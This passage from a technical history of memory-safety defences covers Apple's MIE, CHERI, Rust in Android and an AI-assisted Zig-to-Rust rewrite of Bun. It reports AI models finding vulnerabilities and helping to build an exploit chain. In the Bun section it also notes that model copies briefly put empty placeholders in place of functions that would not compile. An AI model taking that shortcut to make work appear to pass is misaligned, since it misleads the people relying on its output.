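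Apple expected the memory errors that MIE lets through to be too weak or unreliable for a complete exploit. About eight months after Apple announced MIE, Calif built a complete exploit from two such bugs. The exploit does not show that attackers can switch MIE off or get every memory error past it. It also started from a program already running on the Mac, whereas a spyware maker usually has to get onto the phone first.

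Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped Calif find the bugs and write the exploit. According to TechRadar, Anthropic gave Calif and a handful of other technology companies access to the model in April. Calif wrote that the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE took human expertise. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined Calif two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. The team had a working exploit by 1 May, six days after Dang found the bugs, although ironPeak and other outlets reported five days.

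Apple's five years of work on MIE can't be compared directly with Calif's six days, because Apple had to protect the whole system and Calif needed only one way in. Nobody ran the same project without the model, so how much time it saved is unknown. The people involved were specialists, and Calif presented the result as a test of what experts can do with the best models.

In October, at the Hexacon security conference in Paris, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro, a hack that gives full control of the phone. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) describes it as the first since iOS 9 on current hardware to survive a restart without help from a computer. Calif used AI models, including some from Anthropic, to help with the analysis and the search for bugs. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that the researchers got past MIE, but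 Calif's *iPhone* (2026) contains videos and says the details will come later.

On 3 November Calif showed an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, a setting that turns off features to protect people at high risk. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* that the victim had to accept a PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files with nearby devices. Stefan Esser of Calif told the news site Heise that the app that opens these files has MIE only when Lockdown Mode is on. He said the team had bypassed the protection, but Rechsteiner's wording doesn't make clear whether he meant MIE or Lockdown Mode.

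The evidence for a bypass is strongest on the Mac, where Calif named the software version, stated that MIE was on and later reported a fix. The iPhone demonstrations suggest that the problem is not limited to the Mac, but outsiders can check less of the evidence for them. Esser's remark also shows that a phone can have MIE without using it in every app that opens a stranger's file.

### CHERI

SRI International and the University of Cambridge began the CHERI project in 2010. CHERI replaces ordinary pointers with hardware capabilities, which are pointers that carry limits on their own use. "Capability" here means this kind of pointer, not an AI model's abilities.

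On a 64-bit processor, an ordinary pointer is a 64-bit address. A CHERI capability is twice as long and also contains bounds, which are the lowest and highest addresses it can reach, and permissions, such as the right to read, write or run what is there. One more bit, the validity tag, marks the capability as genuine. Unlike the tags in MTE, this bit is not secret. The processor keeps it outside ordinary memory, so programs cannot write to it directly.

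A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. If a program writes ordinary data over part of a stored capability, the processor clears the validity tag. The bytes remain in memory, but the program can no longer use them as a pointer.

When the computer starts, the first software to run holds capabilities to all of memory. The operating system gives each program narrower ones, and the program's allocator narrows them again for each object.

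Suppose a program has a ten-byte buffer for a name, at addresses 1600 to 1609, and the next object starts at 1616. The program receives a capability whose bounds are exactly those of the buffer. A user types a 12-letter name, and the program copies it into the buffer one letter at a time. The first ten writes succeed. The eleventh goes to address 1610, outside the bounds, so the processor raises a fault instead of writing the letter. MTE would allow this write because 1610 is in the same 16-byte block as the buffer.

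| What happens | Memory tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes to 1610 | No fault | Fault |
| The program writes on into the next object, at 1616 | Fault, if neighbours always have different tags | Fault |
| The program uses the buffer's pointer to reach a distant object | Fault 15 times in 16, with random tags | Fault |
| An attacker overwrites a stored pointer with a chosen address | Fault, unless the attacker supplies the right tag | Fault |
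| An overflow goes from one part of an object to another | No fault | No fault by default |
| The program uses an old pointer after another object has taken the same place | Fault 15 times in 16, with random tags | No fault unless software has revoked the pointer |

The last two rows show CHERI's main gaps. Compilers can narrow the bounds of a pointer to one part of an object, which would protect the travel class in the booking record. But some C programs use such a pointer to find the rest of the object, and narrower bounds would break them, so this option is off by default.

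Old pointers are a problem because bounds record where an object was but not whether the program has freed it. Nathaniel Filardo and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with Cornucopia, which keeps freed memory out of use until it has found all leftover capabilities to that memory and cleared their validity tags. The search is practical because the validity tags identify which values in memory are pointers. An old pointer may still reach the freed object before the search finishes, but it can never reach a new object in the same place.

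In 2020, Nicolas Joly, Saif ElSherei and Saar Amar at Microsoft examined the memory errors reported to the company in 2019. They estimated that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. They based this estimate on past bugs, not on attacks against Windows on CHERI hardware, which did not exist. "Stopped" usually means that the program crashes instead of giving the attacker control, so an attacker could still use many of these bugs to take a service offline.

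### What the proofs cover

CHERI's central rules are simple enough to state mathematically. In 2020 Kyndylan Nienhuis and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that an early CHERI instruction set obeys them. Two years later Thomas Bauereiss and colleagues did the same for Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, working from Arm's own 62,000-line specification.

The main theorem covers the capabilities that running code can reach, either directly or by loading them from memory it can access. No sequence of instructions can increase the rights these capabilities give unless the code passes control to a different protected part of the system. Some of these transfers have to give new rights, for example when a program calls the kernel.

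The theorem holds for all code, including code an attacker wrote, so an operator can use capabilities to confine untrusted code inside a process, as software fault isolation does. The untrusted code receives capabilities to its own memory, and the theorem guarantees that it cannot turn them into access to anything else. MTE offers no such guarantee, because hostile code in the same process can put any tag on a pointer and can try all 16.

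The proof is about the specification, and a real chip could differ from it. In 2025 Louis-Emile Ploix and colleagues narrowed this gap for CHERIoT-Ibex, a small CHERI processor, by proving that its circuit design reads and writes memory exactly as the specification requires, though a manufactured chip could still differ from the design.

Software must also use the hardware correctly. If an allocator gives two objects overlapping bounds, or an operating system gives a program a capability that covers too much memory, the processor enforces the wrong limits. The theorems also do not cover timing, so they do not rule out leaks like Spectre.

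### Morello and the cost of CHERI

Arm built the Morello board for research and released it in January 2022 as part of a British government programme. It had four processor cores adapted from a commercial server design. Companies and universities could use it to test how much work CHERI required, but Arm did not sell it as a product.

Before the boards arrived, Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson had tested a set of desktop programs on simulated CHERI hardware. To adapt the programs, they changed roughly 1,600 of about six million lines of C and C++, or 0.026 per cent. They also reviewed past security flaws in the software and estimated that CHERI would have stopped about 74 per cent of them. That estimate is close to Microsoft's figure for different software, which makes both more credible. But Watson was one of CHERI's designers, and both teams had to judge from old reports what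 an attacker could have done.

Speed was harder to assess, because Arm had adapted an existing processor quickly and some parts of it handled capabilities badly. In 2023 Watson and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 15 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks when programs used capabilities for every pointer. They estimated that a better processor could reduce this to 2 or 3 per cent. Programs with many pointers also need more memory, since each pointer takes twice the space, and searching for old pointers takes additional time.

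Even at 15 per cent, CHERI's overhead is far lower than that of enforcing complete memory safety for C in software, and about the same as that of the first version of CFI, which protected much less. CHERI's larger drawback is that customers need new processors, and programs have to be recompiled to get the full benefit.

### CHERIoT and commercial chips

Capability hardware is easier to introduce in small devices, because one company often controls the chip and all the software on it. Microsoft researchers developed CHERIoT for the microcontrollers in such devices and made the design public in 2023. These chips usually don't give each program its own address space, so a single memory error can expose the whole device. CHERIoT uses capabilities to catch these errors and to isolate the device's software components from one another.

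It also handles old pointers more strictly than Cornucopia. The processor records which memory the program has freed. Whenever code loads a capability from memory, the processor checks this record and clears the capability's validity tag if the object has been freed. An old pointer therefore stops working as soon as the program frees the object, without waiting for a search.

Amar and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of capability hardware on a standard benchmark for small processors. The score fell by about 6 per cent on one core. It fell by about 21 per cent on the smaller Ibex core, partly because that core has a narrower connection to memory and needs extra time to load a capability.

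Some companies have begun to sell CHERI technology. In October 2023, Codasip announced a CHERI processor design that other chip makers can license, and SCI Semiconductor has developed ICENI, a family of microcontrollers based on CHERIoT. The CHERI Alliance, a trade body, started in 2024, and RISC-V International, which maintains an open instruction set, has been working on a standard version of CHERI. None of the major phone, desktop or server processors uses CHERI.

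### Few users and few attackers

CHERI has few users, which weakens any argument from its record. Google pays large rewards for escapes from Chrome or KVM, and spyware makers spend millions of dollars on iPhone exploits. Hardly anyone has a comparable reason to attack a research board. If nobody has published a general bypass of CHERI, that may be because few capable people have spent months looking for one.

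Jacobs and colleagues note that researchers needed more than a decade to show that randomising code could not by itself prevent code reuse, although many people were working on the subject. They call a defence fragile if it fails when an assumption about its surroundings no longer holds. CHERI may be fragile in this sense, because it relies on assumptions about allocators, compilers, operating systems and speculative execution.

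The objection applies much less to the properties the theorems cover. Even with more time, an attacker cannot find a sequence of instructions that widens a capability, unless the specification or the proof is wrong or the chip departs from the specification. CHERI also has no secret tag to guess or leak, so an attack like TikTag would not help anyone forge a capability. In this respect it resembles seL4.

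No one has formally proved that a complete CHERI system is hard to break into. The estimates that it would stop two thirds or three quarters of past flaws come from expert judgement about bugs found on other hardware. People writing exploits for CHERI would instead look for bugs that the processor permits: overflows within an object, logic errors, and trusted code that holds more rights than it needs. How often such bugs would be enough for a full exploit will remain unclear until more people have both the hardware and a reason to attack it.

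The evidence on Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) comes from attacks, since Apple has published no proof of its design. Apple's own security researchers spent five years attacking it. Millions of people also carry a device worth attacking, which is why outsiders could learn within eight months that some bugs get past MIE.

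## 2015 to 2026: memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages stop programmers from writing most of the pointer errors that memory tagging and CHERI catch while a program is running. The idea is older than any of the mitigations described so far, since Lisp dates from 1958 and Java from 1995. But these languages need extra software to manage memory while a program runs, which made them a poor fit for kernels, drivers and browser engines. Rust, whose first stable version came out in May 2015, gives similar guarantees without that software.

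### How the language removes the error

To prevent spatial errors, the language stores each array's length with the array. Before reading or writing a position in the array, the program checks that the position is within range and stops with an error if it isn't. In Java or Rust, Alice Smith's overlong surname would have caused an error instead of changing her travel class.

Most memory-safe languages, including Java, JavaScript and Go, prevent temporal errors with garbage collection. A collector runs alongside the program and frees only objects that the program can no longer reach through any pointer, so no pointer is left dangling. The collector uses extra memory and processor time, and it may pause the program.

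Rust's compiler does the equivalent work before the program runs. Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the compiler adds instructions that free the value when its owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but only if the compiler can establish that the reference will not outlive the value. These four lines break that rule:

```rust
let name = String::from("Smith");
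let label = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{label}");
```

The first line stores a surname, and the second creates a reference to it called *label*. The third line frees the surname, and the fourth tries to print it through *label*. Rust's compiler rejects this program. Without the fourth line it would compile, because nothing would use *label* after the surname was freed. A similar program in C would usually compile and then read freed memory.

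A second rule is that no other code may hold a reference to a value while one piece of code can change it. This prevents a common error in which a list grows and moves to a larger area of memory, but an old pointer still points to its previous location.

The rules of memory-safe languages do not depend on a secret, and they block the first two steps in the attack model of Szekeres and colleagues. An attacker may still be able to crash a program by making it fail a bounds check.

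### Android's figures

Google announced support for Rust in Android in April 2021. In December 2022, it reported that nobody had yet found a memory safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, while many of Android's C and C++ components had historically contained more than one per thousand lines (Google, 2022).

Memory safety vulnerabilities across Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%* reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives the latest share and shows a steady decline in the years between.

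| Year | Memory-error vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | No figure given | Below 20% |

Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, published the 2025 figure that November. He expected it to change little because Android normally allows 90 days for a fix, so most of the year's flaws were already known.

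By then Android had about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Researchers have had longer to search the older code, and some of it does especially risky work, such as decoding media files. Those differences probably explain part of the gap but seem unlikely to explain most of it.

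Most mitigations slow programs down or create extra work for developers, but Vander Stoep reports that Rust saved Google's engineers time. They spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

### Why the total fell without a rewrite

Google mostly left Android's old C and C++ in place and switched new code to memory-safe languages. This can reduce the total number of vulnerabilities because old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. In 2024 Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the density falls by a constant percentage each year, it halves every 1.7 to 2.8 years.

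Suppose a system contains 1,000 undiscovered memory errors, and each year people find and fix a quarter of those that remain. If new code adds 250 errors a year, the total stays at 1,000. The table shows how the total falls if new code stops adding errors.

| Year | Errors at the start | Found and fixed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 750 | 188 |
| 3 | 563 | 141 |
| 4 | 422 | 105 |
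| 5 | 316 | 79 |
| 6 | 237 | 59 |

In a simple model where nobody adds memory-unsafe code or rewrites old code, yearly discoveries of memory-safety vulnerabilities fall by 76 per cent in five years. Android's fell by at least 78 per cent between 2019 and 2024, even though Google was still adding C++, so the real fall was faster than the model would predict once that new code is included.

The timing also suggests that Rust was not the only cause. By 2022, the count had already fallen by 138, most of the total drop. Until then, Rust made up very little of the growth in the low-level code that Google wrote for Android. Some new code was in Java or Kotlin, which are also memory-safe. Better testing before release and changes in what researchers chose to look for may also have lowered the count.

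The falling share also exaggerates the improvement because the number of other vulnerabilities rose. If 223 memory errors were 76 per cent of the total in 2019, Android had about 70 other vulnerabilities that year. The same calculation gives about 158 for 2022. Had that number stayed at 70, memory errors would have been 55 per cent of the 2022 total instead of 35. The difference in density between the languages is therefore better evidence for Rust than the trend in Android's totals.

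### Unsafe code and calls into C

Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, require direct use of memory addresses. Rust allows this in blocks that the programmer marks *unsafe*. Most of the compiler's checks still apply there, but the programmer has to make sure that any raw pointers are valid.

About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as Android's C and C++, they would have produced about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found only one. Vander Stoep says nobody knows exactly why the number is so low. He suggests it may be because reviewers look harder at unsafe blocks and programmers wrap them in small pieces of code that can be checked separately.

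The one error was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. An attacker could not have exploited it on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo puts inaccessible pages around large buffers, so the overflow would have crashed the program before it reached other memory. Some manufacturers use a different allocator, and Google is trying to make Scudo compulsory. Rust's memory-safety rules had an exception, so an older kind of mitigation was still useful here.

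Rust programs also call libraries written in C, and a memory error in the C part can change any data in the process, including the Rust part's data. Mergendahl and co-authors showed that adding Rust to a program can therefore make it easier to attack. According to a summary by Jacobs and colleagues, the researchers considered a C or C++ program protected by CFI. When developers rewrote part of the program in Rust, that part had no CFI checks, because safe Rust code cannot corrupt a function pointer. An attacker could use a memory error in the remaining C code to overwrite a pointer in the Rust part, and the program would follow it.

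The Rust code made indirect calls without the checks that CFI depends on, and the rest of the program could write to Rust's memory without following the rules that Rust's safety depends on. Developers can add the missing checks by applying CFI to the Rust code too, but they then have to keep a mitigation that Rust was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Compiler errors and logic flaws

Rust's guarantees also depend on the compiler. In 2024 a project called cve-rs used a compiler flaw, first reported in 2015, to cause buffer overflows in Rust without any unsafe code. Nobody is likely to write such code by accident, but someone could do it on purpose. A hostile author doesn't need the flaw, because they can use an unsafe block or delete files through the operating system. Memory-safe languages help protect a program from malicious input, but the computer still needs protection from programs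 that are themselves malicious. An AI agent that writes its own Rust therefore needs a sandbox as much as one that writes C.

V8's problem with just-in-time compilers also affects Wasmtime, a Rust program that compiles untrusted WebAssembly into machine code. Rust's compiler checks Wasmtime but not the code Wasmtime produces. *Provenance Record* (2026), from The Machine Herald, a news site that uses AI to write its articles, mentions a language model's audit of Wasmtime, which found 12 vulnerabilities, including two critical sandbox escapes, but does not give the causes of the vulnerabilities.

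Logic flaws need no memory error at all. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found, and by November it included several in memory-safe software:

| Program | Language | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| gitoxide, a version of the Git code-sharing tool | Rust | A malicious code repository could run commands on the user's computer |
| runc, which starts containers | Go | A container image could cause writes to the host's files |
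| Gitea, a site for sharing code | Go | A key for one repository could expose data from others |
| Ghost, a publishing system | JavaScript | Anyone could read the database without logging in |

In the gitoxide case, the attacker could run commands of their choosing, although Rust may have enforced all its rules. The runc flaw let an attacker cross a container boundary in much the same way. The same ledger lists a use of freed memory in a Rust file of Suricata, a network monitor that combines C and Rust, but doesn't show whether the fault began in the C or the Rust.

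### A memory error in a virtual machine monitor

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 7 April 2026) reports a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates a virtual machine's devices. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, and cloud services were already using it.

The error was in an unsafe operation and let a hostile system inside the virtual machine write outside the intended memory in the monitor's process on the host. The model could easily have used this to crash the monitor, but it failed to build an exploit that would run code on the host. The team thought an attacker might be able to combine the error with others.

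Anthropic did not name the program, because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. It published a cryptographic hash of its evidence so it could later prove what it had known, and promised details within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In July the post still included the hash but no details.

The program was probably Firecracker. On the same day in April, AWS announced a fix for an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. Anthropic's ledger now lists that flaw too. Both companies described a monitor written in a memory-safe language and a write from the virtual machine into the host process. However, Anthropic described the flaw it had found as unpatched on the day AWS released the fix, and neither company appears to have said publicly that the two flaws are the same.

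The Firecracker flaw let a virtual machine change a setting that the code treated as fixed once a simulated device had started. An attacker needed full control of the system inside the virtual machine, and running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom kernel. The faulty component was optional and off by default, and AWS said the flaw affected none of its services.

Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, a security vendor's blog post, argues from this case that AI will explore even the smallest and best-built monitors faster than people can audit and patch them. One flaw without a known exploit is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that a model can find a memory error in the small part of a Rust program where such errors are still possible.

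### AI and the cost of rewriting

Until recently, few companies could afford to rewrite a large program in a safer language. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years because developers keep adding features to the original that the new version has to match.

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, moved to Rust in 11 days. It had consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains that the team was tired of fixing the same kinds of memory error one by one. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account comes from the company that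 sells the model.

Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust. The model also worked out how long the program would need each stored piece of data. Up to 64 copies of the model then translated the files. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasons for it.

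None of the first translation worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. At one stage they substituted empty placeholders for functions that would not compile, until Sumner changed the instructions. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May 2026, after it passed every test on six platforms.

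At public prices, the model's work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. At 31 cents per line, translating the Linux kernel's 30 million lines of C would cost about $9 million. The real cost would be higher, since much of the kernel can only be tested on particular hardware, but the price of translation alone would no longer rule out translating the kernel.

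The new version was also 2 to 5 per cent faster in Sumner's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used it since June. Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code and found the version number of the Rust edition, which had not yet been released.

### Flaws in the translated program

By July the team knew of 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the model put a necessary action inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the feature worked in testing but failed for users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release.

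The compiler did not catch every memory error. In one case, Rust would have freed an object while a C library still had its address, and the library would then have freed it again. This compiled, but one of the reviewing copies found the error before Sumner merged the code.

In another case, the translation to Rust copied an old bug from the Zig version and set a limit too low, which made the bug possible to trigger. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before it could write past the end of an array. Zig can make the same check, but Bun had turned it off in its macOS and Linux releases for speed.

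About 4 per cent of the translated code is in unsafe blocks, similar to Android's share. But Android's figure of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines may not apply to Bun, because Android's programmers wrote their Rust from scratch, while the model copied the structure of a program designed for manual memory management. Bun's own tests are weak evidence of how it handles hostile input, and copies of one model may overlook the same mistakes when they review each other's work.

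After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with Anthropic's tools and began testing Bun's parsers continuously with generated input. That testing had led to around 15 fixes by July. Nobody has published a count of security flaws per line for the finished program. Sumner expects unsafe code to shrink as the team reworks the translation, but Bun will still use several C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine.

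## How long each mitigation held, and why some lasted

The table below collects dates from the five historical sections. In the column for the first public bypass, the figure in brackets is the time since publication. In the next two columns, it is the time since a major product first shipped with the mitigation switched on, and a minus sign means the bypass came first. "By" marks the latest possible date.

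| Mitigation | Published | On by default | First public bypass | First general bypass | Routine use of a bypass | What it still stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Dec 1997 | Aug 2004 | Jan 1998 (1 month) | May 2000 (−4 years) | By 2012 (up to 8 years) | Overflows that run straight along the stack into a return address |
| Non-executable memory | Apr 1997 | Aug 2004 | Aug 1997 (4 months) | Aug 1997 (−7 years) | By 2012 (up to 8 years) | Injected code |
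| ASLR | Jul 2001 | Jan 2007 | Dec 2001 (5 months) | Jul 2002 (−4½ years) | By 2012 (up to 6 years) | Attackers with no leak and no cheap way to guess |
| CFI, loose policy | 2005 | Nov 2014 | May 2014 (9 years) | May 2014 (−6 months) | Unknown | Jumps into the middle of functions |
| CFI, strict policy | 2005 | 2016 | 2015 (10 years) | 2015 (−1 year) | Unknown | Calls to functions of the wrong type |
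| Pointer authentication | 2016 | 2018 | By Jun 2022 (up to 6 years) | By Jun 2022 (up to 4 years) | Unknown | Changed pointers without a valid check value |
| Memory tagging, random tags | 2018 or 2019 | Not yet | By Jun 2024 (up to 6 years) | By Jun 2024 | Unknown | Most stray accesses, while the tags stay secret |
| Apple's MIE | Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | May 2026 (8 months) | None known | Not applicable | The older exploit chains that Apple tested |
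| Chrome's sandbox | Sep 2008 | Sep 2008 | Mar 2012 (3½ years) | None known | Not applicable | Attackers without a second flaw |
| Firecracker | 2018 | 2018 | Oct 2026 (8 years) | None known | Not applicable | Attackers without a flaw in Firecracker or its host |
| seL4 | 2009 | Unknown | None known | None known | Not applicable | Memory errors in the kernel's C code |
| CHERI | 2010 | Not yet | Unknown | None known | Not applicable | Forged pointers and accesses outside an object |
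| Safe Rust | 2015 | 2021, in Android | None known from input alone | None known | Not applicable | Memory errors |

The table takes dates from original announcements where possible, because histories disagree about some of them. *Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, gives both January 1998 and January 1999 for StackGuard's release. The table follows that paper for the first attack on ASLR, for which it cites the second half of Nergal's Phrack article. The date for CFI in Chrome comes from NCC Group's *Exploitation Mitigations* (2023), a list for exploit developers.

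Canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR each lasted less than six months before somebody published a bypass. A general bypass for each of these three, and for both forms of CFI, was public before a major vendor turned the mitigation on.

### How far to trust the intervals

The second interval depends heavily on what counts as a general bypass. For non-executable memory, four answers are defensible. If calling an existing library function is enough, the bypass came seven years before Microsoft shipped DEP. If the attacker must be able to chain several functions, it came in December 2001, less than three years before DEP. The method for switching DEP off on Windows dates from October 2005, a year after release, and Shacham's proof that attackers could build any computation from existing code dates from 2007, about three years after release.

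The date for canaries can be disputed in a similar way. The attack of May 2000 needed a pointer between the buffer and the canary, and Microsoft had begun rearranging variables before it compiled Windows with canaries. But according to van der Veen and colleagues, David Litchfield got past canaries on Windows by corrupting the pointers that Windows uses to clean up after a failed canary check. The check worked, but the designers had assumed that nothing dangerous could happen between detecting the damage and stopping the program. Microsoft later adopted a countermeasure by Matt Miller, so this may have been a flaw in one implementation rather than a general bypass.

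Bypasses that are kept secret make mitigations appear to have lasted longer than they did, by an unknown amount. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) had data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 zero-day exploits, which target flaws before the vendor has a patch, and noted how little public research exists on them.

Lack of attention has the same effect. CFI appears to have lasted nine years, but for most of that time no major product used it and few people had a reason to attack it. Its first general bypass appeared once researchers had produced versions practical enough to deploy. The empty cells for seL4 and CHERI are hard to interpret for the same reason.

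### What separates the entries that lasted

Whether a mitigation relies on a secret partly explains how long it held. Canaries, ASLR, pointer authentication and random memory tags all do, and for each one somebody has shown how to leak the secret or guess it safely. Attackers also got around non-executable memory and CFI, which don't rely on a secret. But non-executable memory still blocks injected code after almost 30 years, whereas an attacker who learns a program's layout gets past ASLR completely.

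Removing the memory error also seems to help mitigations last. Safe Rust, CHERI and seL4 remove it in different ways, and none has a known general bypass. But Jacobs and colleagues describe a gap in CHERI's protection. If a program mistakes one type of object for another, an attacker may be able to make it use a genuine capability in the wrong place. The attacker could then redirect function calls within the program, but could not escape from a part of it that CHERI isolates.

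Chrome's sandbox and Firecracker do not fit this explanation, because they leave every memory error in place and act only after an attack has succeeded. Still, neither has had a general bypass, since each known escape needed a new flaw. Like Rust and CHERI, they may have lasted because their rules are broad. Non-executable memory forbids one technique, so an attacker can reach the same goal with another. A sandbox forbids the goal itself, which is access to anything outside, so the attacker has to find a mistake in its implementation. There are too few entries to establish that breadth is the reason.

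Incomplete coverage accounts for many early bypasses. WeLiveSecurity's *Windows exploitation in 2013* (2014) describes how attackers defeated ASLR on Windows by using hxds.dll, a Microsoft Office library that Microsoft had compiled without ASLR support. On Linux, Fresi-Roglia and co-authors estimated that their attack on ASLR and non-executable memory would work on 95.6 per cent of 32-bit x86 programs and 61.8 per cent of 64-bit ones, largely because most programs loaded at a fixed address. Vendors can close such gaps, as Microsoft did when it fixed the Office library in December 2013, and Microsoft (2014) lists other updates that broke known ASLR bypasses. However, fuller coverage does not protect against information leaks.

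The size of the trusted computing base matters mainly for sandboxes and virtual machines. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, analysed the browser sandbox escapes that Google's threat researchers found in real attacks in 2025. All of them exploited components of the operating system or the device, including graphics software for two makes of phone chip, rather than a flaw generic to the browser sandbox. The Firecracker escapes of 2026 likewise went through the host's Linux kernel. Both cases suggest that attackers target the weakest component a boundary depends on. But the entries with the smallest trusted base, seL4 and CHERI, also have mathematical proofs and few attackers, so the table cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of the other two.

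### Could anyone have foreseen the failures?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that many defences failed because their designers made bad assumptions, and that a more systematic check would have exposed them. They call a defence fragile if it fails when one of its assumptions is false or only partly true. These assumptions can be about what the attacker can do, where the defence runs, or how it interacts with other software.

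One model represents an attack as a graph. Each node is something the attacker has, such as the ability to read memory or knowledge of where code is, and each edge is an action that turns one of these into another. A defence could block any of more than 50 edges. It could also withhold four kinds of knowledge: the location and contents of code, and those of data.

To test a defence, an analysis program removes the edges that the defence blocks. It starts with an attacker who can only supply input to a target program that has allocated some memory. It then adds every ability whose requirements the attacker meets, and repeats this until there are no more to add. If the attacker can still reach a goal, such as arbitrary code execution, the design is fragile.

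Suppose a defence shuffles a program's code so that an attacker doesn't know where it is. The attacker can still use a memory error to read memory, which can reveal a pointer to code. With that pointer, the attacker can locate the code and redirect the program, so the design is fragile by this test.

The team applied the test to 40 representative defences. Among those that act on the memory error itself, it found an obvious design flaw in only one, a mode of SoftBound, which is a tool that adds bounds checks to C programs. To save time, this mode checks writes but not reads, so a program can still read a function pointer from the wrong place and call the wrong function. The designers had assumed that only a bad write can corrupt memory.

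These results are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. The team built the graph from attacks that others had already published, so it cannot contain a step that nobody has thought of. The four attacks it rediscovered against SoftBound came from an earlier paper by Jacobs and co-authors. The model also doesn't account for defences that block the right edge but do so too loosely, the weakness that let the 2014 attacks defeat coarse CFI.

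The method is more informative when it examines combinations that nobody has tested thoroughly, such as defences for the C part of a program that also contains Rust. Of 55 minimal sets of defences that blocked every attack on C alone, only four stayed safe next to Rust. All four prevent pointers from becoming invalid. The others catch an invalid pointer only when the C code uses it, and Rust code may use it first, without a check.

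Many graphics processors lack non-executable memory and read-only code. For these processors, the model predicts that bounds checks would still work but CFI would fail, because an attacker could overwrite the program's instructions without changing a pointer.

There is better evidence that the early failures were foreseeable, because some people foresaw them. Solar Designer, Tim Newsham and CFI's inventors pointed out basic limits of non-executable memory, canaries and CFI, respectively, within a day of each one's publication. Vendors still adopted all three in some form because the stronger alternatives had too much overhead.

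### Why strong defences stayed unused

In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues examined what a defence needs besides strength for vendors to adopt it. It must be fast and must almost never stop a program that is working correctly. It should work without source code changes and alongside unprotected libraries, and developers must be able to compile each part of a program separately.

Speed mattered most to adoption. Defences that slowed programs by more than about 10 per cent rarely came into wide use, and some people in industry put the limit at 5 per cent. Most of the figures below come from each tool's own developers, who used different tests, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

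| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| ASLR for libraries | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack in software | 5% | 12% | No |
| ASLR for the whole program, 32-bit | 10% | 26% | No |
| Write integrity testing | 10% | 25% | No |
| CFI, 2005 version | 16% | 45% | No |
| Complete memory safety | 116% | 300% | No |

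Every defence in wide use had an average overhead close to zero, so the real limit for adoption may have been well below 10 per cent. Overhead was not the only obstacle, as write integrity testing shows. This method works out in advance which objects each write in a program may change, blocks any other write, and also checks function calls. In tests by Jacobs and colleagues, it left no way to hijack a program's control flow, although information leaks and some data-only attacks remained possible.

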